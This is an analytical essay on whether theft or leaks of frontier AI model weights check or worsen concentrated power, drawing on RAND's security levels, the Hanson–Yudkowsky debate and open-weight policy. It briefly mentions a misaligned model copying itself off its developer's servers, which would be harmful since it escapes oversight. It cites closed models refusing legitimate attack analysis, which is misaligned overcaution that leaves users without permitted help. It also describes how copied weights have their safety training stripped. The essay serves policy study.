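# Stolen and Leaked AI Model Weights as a Check on Concentrated Power

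## What model weights are and how they escape their owners

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Each model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model without its maker's permission. The makers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, warned prospective investors in 2026 that hackers working for states or its own employees could gain unauthorised access to its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

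People disagree about whether the public is safer when nobody can keep a powerful model secret. Some see a safeguard, because a company or government that cannot keep a model to itself will find it harder to use that model to dominate everyone else. This check is involuntary and needs no court or regulator, so it holds even where the law is weak. Others see mainly a danger, because hostile governments and criminals can obtain the same model, and because a careful developer loses months it might have spent making the model safe. The effect depends largely on who ends up with the copy and what they can do with it.

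### A file of numbers

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights (also called parameters) in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights start out as random numbers. During training, the developer's computers give the model a passage, compare its prediction with the fragment that came next, and adjust every weight slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After trillions of fragments, and further training on conversation and problem-solving, the developer stops changing the weights. The program that does the arithmetic is short by comparison, and nearly everything the model can do comes from the weights.

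GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Our World in Data converts that to roughly 700 gigabytes on disc, or four bytes per weight. Developers have since learned to store weights at lower precision, using fewer bytes for each. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, sixteen times as many as GPT-3. But its file is only a little over twice as large, at 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It fits on one ordinary external drive, and a one-gigabit internet line could carry it in about three and a half hours.

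Producing such a file is expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the money and computing power behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million. Epoch multiplied about 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chip by a rental price of about two dollars an hour. A second calculation from hardware depreciation and electricity gave the same total, but both use the same count of hours, which Epoch had to infer from xAI's vague public statements. The upward trend is clearer than any single figure. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

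The training run is also only the last step of a longer search, in which a company tests ideas at small scale and trains models it never releases. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids the cost of both the search and the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of the research computing budget.

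The size of the file gives the owner one advantage. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a page of code. The owner can therefore limit how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying out Kimi K3 would take eighteen days. Some of the security experts RAND interviewed called such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and damaging to legitimate work.

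### What a copy lacks

RAND names only two things that a thief needs besides the weights: chips to run the model, and its architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation that uses the weights. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and an attacker might also infer it from the structure of the weights file. Developers monitor how customers use their models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. A thief escapes the monitoring, which runs on the owner's servers, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Losing these safeguards matters more than it did a few years ago. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

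The number of chips someone has limits what they can do with a copy of a model. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a working installation on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. The weights alone took up about 103 of the 141 gigabytes of memory on every chip. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out such hardware. A small team can do a great deal with two servers, but they are not enough to serve a country. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and someone who copies a model's weights gets none of that capacity.

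A thief who takes only a model's weights does not get the people who built it or their know-how. A 2024 Epoch AI study attributed 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to research staff. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds their know-how in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and employees' heads, and warns that a brief conversation can be enough to give some of it away. That makes the know-how far easier to carry off than the weights. The thief also lacks the training data, but developers gather much of it from public sources, so it is the easiest of the missing pieces to replace.

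The thief holds one version of a model, frozen on the day of the copy, while the owner keeps the team and the machines that will produce the next version. How long the copy stays valuable depends on how fast the owner moves on. It might be worth more than a single version in two situations, which Banerjee describes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal blog post that lists motives for theft. First, the developer may have trained the model on internal documents, in which case the thief could ask it for trade secrets. Second, the owner may use the model only in-house to speed up AI research. A lagging country that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own research, and the copy would then help to build its successor. Banerjee offers this as reasoning about incentives and cites no case of it. He adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic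 secrets as well, so a real break-in may not separate the file from the know-how.

### Four routes out

In *covert theft*, someone takes the weights and keeps the copy secret, as an intelligence service would. One government gets the model, perhaps along with a few allies or buyers. Banerjee thinks other states might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, though he doubts it would be worth much if free models are only a few months behind. He argues that a state would also have reason to keep quiet, because public knowledge of the theft would hurt it diplomatically. The owner may therefore never find out. Intrusions by state hackers typically last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of never became public. An owner can train a model to respond in a telltale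 way to a secret passphrase, but that test works only if the thief lets outsiders type into the stolen copy. An owner who does learn of the theft cannot get the copy back and can only build a better model. Banerjee also lists a case with no human thief, in which a model that does not share its developer's aims copies itself to computers outside the developer's control.

In a *public leak*, someone posts the weights where anyone can download them, without the owner's consent. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, and the owner learns of the leak about as soon as everyone else does. Banerjee expects ideologically motivated hackers to do this more readily than states, since a state would be publicizing its own crime. RAND counted one certain case and one arguable one by 2024, involving models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and called the loss irreversible. Once people have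 saved copies, a court order against the original site achieves little.

In *distillation*, a rival copies some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. It sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which requires chips and a training operation of its own. The quality of the imitation depends on how well the rival chooses its questions. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of drawing more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. The owner is more likely to notice distillation than covert theft, because every question passes through its servers. Distillation is harder to prove from the finished model. Testers found that Z.ai's model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because a model could pick up the habit from the AI-written text now common on the web. An owner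 can close the offending accounts, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected.

In a *deliberate open release*, the owner chooses to publish the weights, making the model an open-weight model. The public receives the same thing as it would after a leak, usually with documentation and support. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page describes the release as "making frontier intelligence openly available for research, deployment, and further innovation". The company kept some legal control. According to Willison, a business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use the model commercially. Such a licence restrains firms that worry about lawsuits, but not an army or a criminal gang. As with a leak, the owner cannot recall the file.

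### RAND's five security levels

Specialists mostly use a 2024 RAND scale to rate how well a developer protects its weights. The scale ranks a system by the strongest attacker the system would probably defeat.

- **SL1** stops amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who try the same crude attack on everyone.
- **SL2** stops professional hackers who are looking for an easy target and make only a moderate effort.
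- **SL3** stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees and industrial spies.
- **SL4** stops most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which can mount such operations more than a hundred times a year.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which launch only a handful of them.

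Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires the weights to be kept on a network that connects to the outside world only when customers are using the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. The scale has remained in use, and in May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a detailed standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Security takes companies time as well as money. Anthropic put off training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

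RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others maintained that no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. The scale has little relevance to open release, because security measures cannot protect weights that the owner has already published.

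### Three forms of concentrated power

People who worry that AI will concentrate power often mean different things. In a *commercial monopoly*, one company is the only source of a capability that others need, so it can set the price and decide who gets access. The *capture of a state* happens when a small group inside it, such as a president's circle or a security service, frees itself from the courts, the legislature and the voters. AI could make this easier, because rulers depend on many officials and soldiers who might refuse an order, and capable models could do part of their work. *Dominance of one state over others* means that one state's military or economic lead is so large that other governments can no longer refuse its demands.

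A leak may affect each of these differently. Publishing a model's weights can break a monopoly on that model. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, seven companies were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, so customers gained a choice of suppliers more than a lower price. Covert theft does almost nothing for customers, because the thief has good reason to hide the model and, as Banerjee argues of Russia, would lack the chips to undercut the original seller anyway.

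Between states, the situation is nearly reversed. A rival government that secretly steals the weights, and has the hardware to use them, narrows the leader's advantage without giving the weights to anyone else. A public leak also narrows that advantage, but it gives the weights to every other government and private group that has the chips to use them.

It is hardest to judge whether theft checks power when a model is captured from within the country that built it. A copy held by a foreign spy service doesn't help that country's judges or opposition parties, whereas a public leak would give them the model, if they had machines to run it on. RAND's analysis of state attackers is of limited help here because it mostly assumes a foreign government that steals in secret. RAND does caution that a company will find its weights much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services are used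 to operating against targets at home. If an authoritarian government steals a model from a company in a rival country, the theft weakens the rival's hold over other states but also gives the government a new tool for controlling its own population.

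## The case that leaks protect against monopoly and capture

A thief who takes a ship leaves the owner without one. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the owner's file where it was, and afterwards both of them can run the same model. People who see leaks as a safeguard build on this difference. In its strongest form their argument has four steps:

1. Someone who wants to dominate others by means of a model has to be the only one who holds it, or holds anything as good.
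2. Staying the only holder takes secrecy, because the file is small enough to copy and the chips that run it are on sale.
3. No developer can keep the secret from every attacker for long, and attackers will try harder as the model becomes more valuable.
4. A would-be monopolist or usurper must therefore expect a rival to hold the same model before the plan is finished. This lowers what the plan is worth, and some people who would otherwise have tried will leave it alone.

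The third step has the best evidence behind it, including RAND's 2024 findings about leading states and Anthropic's warning to its investors. But neither RAND nor Anthropic quantified how quickly a model would leak, and the fourth step depends on speed. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of obtaining the weights in any given month, an illustrative figure because nobody knows the real one. A plan that needs three months of exclusive access would have an 86% chance of getting it, compared with 54% for a plan that needs a year and 29% for one that needs two years.

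The first step is weaker than it looks, because a model is seldom the whole of anyone's power. Write *s* for the chance that the secret holds until the plan is complete, *E* for the gain if nobody else has the model, *S* for the gain if rivals have it too, and *C* for the cost and risk of trying. The expected gain is

*s* × *E* + (1 − *s*) × *S* − *C*

and the risk of a leak takes (1 − *s*) × (*E* − *S*) off what the plan would bring under perfect secrecy. Take the one-year plan and set *E* at 100. If the plotter has little besides the model, so that *S* is 10, the risk of a leak removes about 41 points of the gain. If the plotter also owns most of the chips, and *S* is 70, it removes about 14. So leaks should discourage slow plans that depend on the model alone. They do much less against a quick plan, or against someone who already commands the chips or the army.

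### A leak that happens and a leak that someone expects

A leak changes what rivals can do, but it deters the model's owner only if the owner suspects it. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and the owner suspects nothing, the owner will plan as though it still had sole control. The copy may help the rival resist, but the two sides may end up in a confrontation that the owner would have avoided had it known. A government may also hold back because it wrongly believes that a rival has stolen its model.

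Deterrence works best when a rival can show what it has. A state can demonstrate a nuclear weapon by testing it in public, but it could not show that it had stolen weights without admitting the theft. Banerjee's point about the diplomatic consequences of such an admission suggests that it would rather not. A would-be monopolist therefore has to rely on a general impression of how prone the industry is to leaks.

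That impression could lead a plotter to move faster, since someone who expects to lose exclusive access within a year has a reason to act within months. In the example above, shortening a one-year plan to three months raises the chance of keeping the secret from 54% to 86%. The plotter could also spend more on security or let fewer people reach the file. Some people add that weak security discourages companies from racing, but that claim is more about the pace of AI than about who controls it.

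There is little sign so far that the risk of theft deters companies from pursuing a lead in AI. Anthropic spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, so it evidently expects its lead to be profitable even though its weights may not stay secret. It is harder to judge whether the risk deters political plots. Nobody who had dropped a plan to seize power would announce it, so we can learn almost nothing from the absence of known cases.

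### Whether leaks keep up with the leader

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in 2008 that leaks had made great inventions less and less likely to leave one group dominant. He was debating Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who feared that a single AI project could take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. Hanson argued that the gap between the best competitor and the rest widens when competitors have unequal resources or can build each win on the last. Leaks narrow the gap by letting the others copy the leader, and shared technical standards help them understand what they copy. He advised anyone who feared a single winner to encourage whatever narrows the gap.

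Hanson's evidence was historical. When modern human brains appeared, a few thousand individuals at most became the ancestors of everyone alive. The first farmers gained less from their lead. In Europe, Africa and Bali they supplied roughly 20 to 50% of the later population, because the people they invaded learned to farm quickly enough to survive. The gains from industry spread more widely still. Hanson estimated that Western Europe, which industrialised first, had increased its relative number of descendants by a factor of less than 2.5. He attributed the trend mainly to information becoming easier to copy.

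Counting descendants can understate how much one group dominates another, though. European states ruled much of the world for generations while the people they ruled went on having children. Hanson granted that Western Europe had gained more in income than in numbers, and that a nation leading in machine intelligence might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. The history he cites supports the claim that inventions eventually spread, but it is less reassuring for people who live under whoever had the invention first.

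Hanson was also writing about methods and designs, not stolen weights. A weights file is more useful than a leaked idea in one respect, because a thief with the necessary chips can run it immediately without understanding it. But the thief learns much less from it about building the next version, so the leader can pull away again.

Yudkowsky replied that the effect of sharing depends on how abruptly a technology advances. If progress is smooth, nobody pulls far ahead even when competitors share nothing. If it is fairly steep, a leader who keeps its discoveries private will outgrow everyone through compound gains, and sharing prevents this. But if progress comes in sudden jumps, whoever makes the next discovery can take over even if competitors had shared everything until then. Leaks therefore decide the outcome only when progress is steep but not sudden. In a passage reproduced in *Yudkowsky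 vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in this category but expected AI to advance in jumps, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hanson put the chance that one hand-built AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Yudkowsky also raised the possibility that a competitor could stop sharing its own work while privately building on what others published. A state with the best security and the best spies could do the same with stolen models, collecting everyone else's while losing none of its own, so leaks would widen its lead.

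The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to Yudkowsky's view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought a single project was likely to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, unless developers had combined their efforts beforehand. According to Hanson's review that year, Bostrom accepted that several projects might exist but expected the first to finish before the others mattered, because the gaps between them would resemble the years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets.

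Stolen weights could sharply narrow such a gap if the theft came in time. Bostrom thought the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it would more likely take minutes to a few years than decades. At the illustrative rate of 5% a month, a rival has about a 1% chance of obtaining the weights during a week-long climb and about an 84% chance during a three-year one. People disagree about leaks largely because they disagree about how long the climb would last.

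Hanson's main objection in the review was that one small project could not plausibly improve software so much faster than the rest of the world put together. He argued that ability across many tasks probably takes thousands of good software modules, and that no single project could produce better versions of that many. If he is right, no project will get so far ahead that it takes a theft to stop it. He also made a smaller point that helps the case for leaks. A project that isolates itself keeps others from building on its gains, but it gives up revenue that would help it grow. A company that sells access to earn that revenue lets customers distil the model and has to connect it to the outside world. This applies less to a government, which can fund a hidden project from taxes.

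### What Bostrom found about openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked who would end up with power if developers promptly released their source code and methods. If everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are computing power and data. More groups can then work near the frontier, and any one of them is less likely to monopolise the benefits. Elon Musk had given this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that nobody could hold AI superpower if everyone had AI.

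Bostrom's paper only partly supports leaks as a check on concentrated power. A thief usually takes a finished model, whereas the developers he describes also give away the knowledge behind it, so a leak should equalise less. Equalising software also favours whoever has the most computing power, so Bostrom expected influence after advanced AI to follow existing wealth and political power more closely. Someone who fears an unknown laboratory's lucky breakthrough may welcome this, but it doesn't help someone who fears a government that owns data centres.

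He also described a case in which openness makes capture by a small group more likely. Suppose chips are already plentiful and one last insight would produce a sudden leap in ability. If every group had to make all the earlier discoveries itself, a large organisation's advantage over a small one would be more than proportional to its size. If the earlier discoveries are public, a group's chance of finding the last insight is roughly proportional to its size. A small team that would have had no hope under secrecy might then win, and it would answer to fewer people than a large company or a national project.

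Bostrom also listed drawbacks, including that a leader whose rivals are close behind can no longer pause to make a model safe. This drawback is central to the case against leaks.

### Customers and rival states

Leaks do less to weaken a commercial monopoly than the basic argument implies. A hospital or bank that ran stolen weights would risk a lawsuit from their owner, so law-abiding customers would gain much less from a leak than from an authorised release, though this risk would not deter criminals.

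The owner would keep other advantages too. Bostrom points out that copying takes time, during which the originator has a near-monopoly even if it has told everyone the idea. An inventor can also profit by owning something that the idea makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company develops a technique for reaching its own difficult ore and earns money from it even when other mines copy the method. An AI company's equivalents are its data centres and the customers who have built their work around its products.

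The argument is strongest between states. No court stops an intelligence service from using a model it has stolen, and a rival with enough chips can use the copy on the same problems as the owner. A government that hoped to use its lead to issue ultimatums would have to consider that a rival might have the same model. Ted Hall, a young physicist on the American atomic bomb project, reasoned in a similar way when he passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The protection is narrow, however. If the United States and China hold the same model, each has a reason to be careful with the other, but a small country without the weights or the chips still has to deal with two governments that have both.

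### An insider who publishes the weights

When the danger is a faction inside the country that built the model, a foreign thief is little help to its citizens, but an insider might be. If an engineer or official discovered that a president's circle or a company's chief executive planned to use a model to escape the control of courts and voters, publishing the weights would immediately end the faction's exclusive access.

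Few people could leak a model's weights. Officials who only use the model have no access to the file, and neither do most of the developer's employees. Those who do have access work under the measures that RAND recommends against disgruntled staff and spies. One of these, a limit on how fast data can leave, could stretch the copying over weeks and give someone time to notice. Measures that stop spies also stop conscientious employees, so a country that protects its weights well against foreign states gives up most of the safeguard that leaks could provide at home.

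Even if the engineer succeeded, the plotters' opponents would need servers to run the model. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties seldom own servers that can run a very large model, so they would have to rent them from cloud companies, which a government in the middle of a coup could order to refuse. Even with a few servers, the opposition could run only a tiny fraction as many copies as the plotters, who would have thousands doing the work of officials who might otherwise have disobeyed.

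Published weights could help more if a faction had trained the model to secretly obey a few people, or to behave differently for them. Outside researchers with the weights could test for this in ways that a company need not allow on its own servers. These tests take time, so they would be most useful months before anyone tried to take power, when the insider would probably have little evidence of a plot. Once the plot was clear, it would be too late for testing, and publishing the weights might not help at all.

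For most plots, the insider has a better option than leaking the weights. A memo, a recording or testimony to a legislature is quick to copy and exposes the plotters without giving everyone else the model. If the insider turns out to be wrong, a newspaper can print a correction, but nobody can take back leaked weights. Researchers who have studied AI-enabled coups also focus mainly on rules and oversight.

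The insider argument is stronger when it rests on the fear of a leak. A faction has to win over, watch or remove everyone who could publish the weights, and each person it recruits might talk. This is a real obstacle, similar to the reliance on officials and soldiers that has brought down many coups. AI weakens it, because a faction can give more of the work to the model and let fewer people near the weights.

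### From stolen models to published ones

Few people defend theft outright. Hanson comes closest when he welcomes leaks as one of several things that limit inequality between developers. More often, people who worry about concentrated power cite the likelihood of theft as a reason to release weights openly and lawfully.

In July 2024 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, each published their views on how the United States should handle AI. Pablo Chavez, a former Google policy executive, described Altman's approach in the ChinaTalk newsletter as more controlled and regulated, and Zuckerberg's as a defence of open-source collaboration. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg treated theft as likely because America's adversaries were good at espionage and most technology companies could do little to stop them from stealing a model that fits on a small portable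 drive. If companies kept their models closed, he expected a few large firms and hostile governments to have the best ones while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without.

Zuckerberg concluded that companies should publish their weights. That follows if an attacker is certain to steal the model anyway, because secrecy then denies the public access without stopping the thief. But security that fails against a leading intelligence agency can still stop amateurs and criminal gangs, as RAND's scale shows, and publishing gives them the weights too. Theft also takes time and sometimes fails, so a rival who might steal a model next year is worse off than one who can download it today. Zuckerberg's premise shows that secrecy does less than its defenders hope, but whether to publish still depends on what everyone else would do with the weights.

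Advocates of open models have mostly not based their case on theft. In July 2026 scores of companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft published. They disputed the idea that closed models are safe by default, writing that such models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Their main argument was that open weights bring competition, lower costs and more control for customers, and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers.

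The signatories also conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They asked for targeted legal measures against unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that theft serves the public. Google and OpenAI signed while keeping their own leading models closed.

The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski shares this fear in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, but proposes a different response. He accepts that capable AI could help people build biological weapons, and understands why some want to centralise access, but objects that a handful of companies now decide who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competitor.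 Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski's main objection was that the company had assumed it had the right to make that decision.

Konwinski rejects openness "at all costs" and wants a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share computing power, state-of-the-art models, staff and public money. A leak would give university researchers the weights of a single model, but not the computing power or colleagues they would need to develop the next one. He admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets.

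Lawful release can already do some of what people hope for from leaks, so a leak adds less as lawfully published models become more capable. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), when Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by two OpenAI models in July 2026, Anthropic's closed models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. An open-weight model from Z.ai did help. Brookings argues that a market with only a few closed providers would concentrate too much power and might let them shape regulation to keep newcomers out. It recommends that open and closed models exist side by side.

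Zuckerberg has since qualified his position. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to bring new safety concerns, and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 he published a 14-page essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which warned against concentrated control of superintelligence and called for it to be "broadly distributed" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also noted that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that is behind has a commercial reason to want the leaders' advantage shared, though this does not make the argument wrong. Muse Glimmer, the model Meta released with the essay, was smaller than its rivals' leading models and ran on a computer with a single graphics card, Reuters reported. Zuckerberg said larger models would follow.

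His 2024 premise also counts against the idea that theft protects the public. If foreign agencies can steal any model they want, then, as he described, a few companies and governments have the best models and everyone else has none. Theft adds a second or third holder, but it does not give access to start-ups or to citizens whose own government misuses the model. Only a public leak would do that, and the agencies best able to steal the weights have the least reason to publish them.

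## The case that leaks arm hostile states, criminals and reckless developers

People who see leaks mainly as a danger make three claims. A hostile state gets a leading model without paying to develop it. A criminal or terrorist gets the model without its safeguards. A careless developer gets a base for building a more powerful model, and skips the tests the original owner would have run. Someone can accept one of these claims and doubt the others, because they depend on different facts about who steals, who has chips and how fast AI is improving.

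### A rival that catches up without paying

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned about theft by hostile states in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, within three or four years. An adversary who copied the model's weights, he argued, would then have the product of trillions of dollars of spending and decades of work. He compared this to Nazi Germany receiving an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos.

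Unlike a bomb, a model can't be used without chips, so the comparison holds only if the thief has them. Aschenbrenner believed that China would have them, and that it might even build data centres faster than the United States. In that case, having an equally good model could be enough for China to win.

He most feared that a model able to do the work of AI researchers would be stolen just as its owner was about to use it for that work, because the American lead would then vanish. He argued that a lead of one or two years would give the United States some room for safety, such as an extra six months to make sure that a superhuman system behaved as intended, while a lead of one or two months would force it to race.

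Aschenbrenner did not think the weights of his day were worth much, and he conceded that stealing GPT-4 without the methods used to build it would do little for China. He worried more about the companies' unpublished methods, which he estimated could be worth as much to China as a tenfold increase in computing power. He still wanted work on protecting weights to begin at once, because redesigning data centres to keep out a leading state would take years.

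His concession about GPT-4 no longer applies to the leading models. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, called discoveries by frontier AI companies a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects key information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a joint statement with two other federal bodies, the NSA added that the threat was not immediate or widespread. Still, intelligence agencies collect encrypted messages and store them until they can read them, so a state that stole a code-breaking method, or a model able to find one, could secretly start decrypting its archive.

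Security has improved, though not enough to meet his standard. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had moved many of its technologies onto machines with no internet connection, restricted sensitive projects to small groups of staff and blocked outside network connections by default to protect its weights, according to the Arabic technology site البوابة التقنية (2025). In December 2026 the same newspaper reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not verify the report. But Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its measures would not stop government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise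 Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether he was right. In 2025 the consultants Edouard and Jeremie Harris said they had learned of one attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*. One such theft does not show that China has the breakthroughs Aschenbrenner meant.

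Aschenbrenner expected the gap between the leading companies' models and open ones to widen considerably. Edison (2026), who graded his essay series in a two-year scorecard written partly with AI, counted this as its one clear failure. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and describes that gap as stable for several years. A state that steals a frontier model therefore gains about half a year over waiting and downloading an open one. That lead means little to a government that wants to translate documents, but it could matter a great deal to one that is trying to break codes, or in the runaway research race that Aschenbrenner described.

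Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also fears hostile states but puts less emphasis on theft. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he said his main concern was that authoritarian governments, above all China's, would build models more powerful than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. He proposed keeping advanced chips from China and stopping large-scale distillation, which he argued could bring China within a few months of the American frontier but could not make it equal. Stolen weights could make China equal, at least until the owner finished its next model, so his argument implies that theft matters more than its absence from his remedies suggests.

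### Why the owner may stop being careful

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, worries more about how theft affects the developer than about what the thief does. He argues that if a rival can immediately steal AI that greatly accelerates research, the developer "can't prioritize safety much without getting outraced".

His own figures help to show why. He thinks AI that made a company's employees ten times faster would speed up its overall progress only about threefold, because chips matter more than labour. Suppose a rival without such AI moves at speed 1 and the leader at speed 3, and any effort the leader spends on safety slows it in proportion. The leader can then spend up to two-thirds of its effort on safety and still keep pace with the rival. If the rival steals the model and uses it equally well, both move at speed 3, and any effort the leader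 spends on safety puts it behind. A thief with fewer chips might reach only speed 2, which would let the leader spend up to a third of its effort on safety without falling behind.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the harm depends on the thief's chips as well as the theft, and that it can happen even if the leader doesn't know about the theft. A leader who suspects a theft will hurry, while one who suspects nothing may take its time and lose its advantage without noticing. Whether companies would really use a secure lead to work on safety is a larger question about how AI races work.

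Stein-Perlman does not think the strongest security is necessary yet, but he thinks companies should prepare for it now because getting there would probably take at least a couple of years. Strong security slows a company's research, so a company that adopts it alone becomes less competitive. The same competition that makes a theft dangerous therefore discourages each company from preventing it, so he concludes that strong security will require companies to coordinate.

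### Controls that end with a copy

An owner that keeps a model on its own servers can later change who may use it and how. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these controls and observe that the owner loses all of them over any downloaded copy. They were writing about deliberate release, but the same holds for a stolen file.

| Control | While the owner hosts the model | Once someone else has a copy |
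|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The owner can scan requests for signs of misuse | The copy runs on other machines, and the owner sees nothing |
| Refusal | The owner trains the model to decline dangerous requests and adds filters that check them | The holder leaves out the filters and retrains the model until it complies |
| Account limits and bans | The owner can slow down or expel a customer | The holder has no account to close |
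| Patches | The owner can fix a weakness for every user at once | The copy keeps the weakness unless the holder wants to fix it |
| Withdrawal | The owner can switch the model off | The copy keeps running |

Anthropic used the last two controls in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and that it understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned about two weeks after the order, according to The Decoder. If a foreign agency had already copied the weights, neither the order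 nor the filter would have affected its copy.

The controls on a hosted model are imperfect too. Anthropic concedes that probably nobody can make a model fully robust against such tricks, and its new filter wrongly flags more harmless programming requests. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through the service that lets customers adapt it. But the owner of a hosted model can detect such an attack and close the account. Removing the protections from a copy is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite another experiment, in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large Meta model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. Both experiments date from 2023, and developers have since looked for protections that would still work in a copied model. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on new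 ways of training open-weight models, which he calls promising.

If a model's weights are stolen covertly, the owner cannot control how the thief uses the model, but it can still control what its own customers do. After a public leak, any customer the owner bans can download the model instead.

A stolen model matters less to rival states once its owner has better ones. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus will be just as able to help five years later, and only better defences would reduce that danger.

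### Criminals and terrorists

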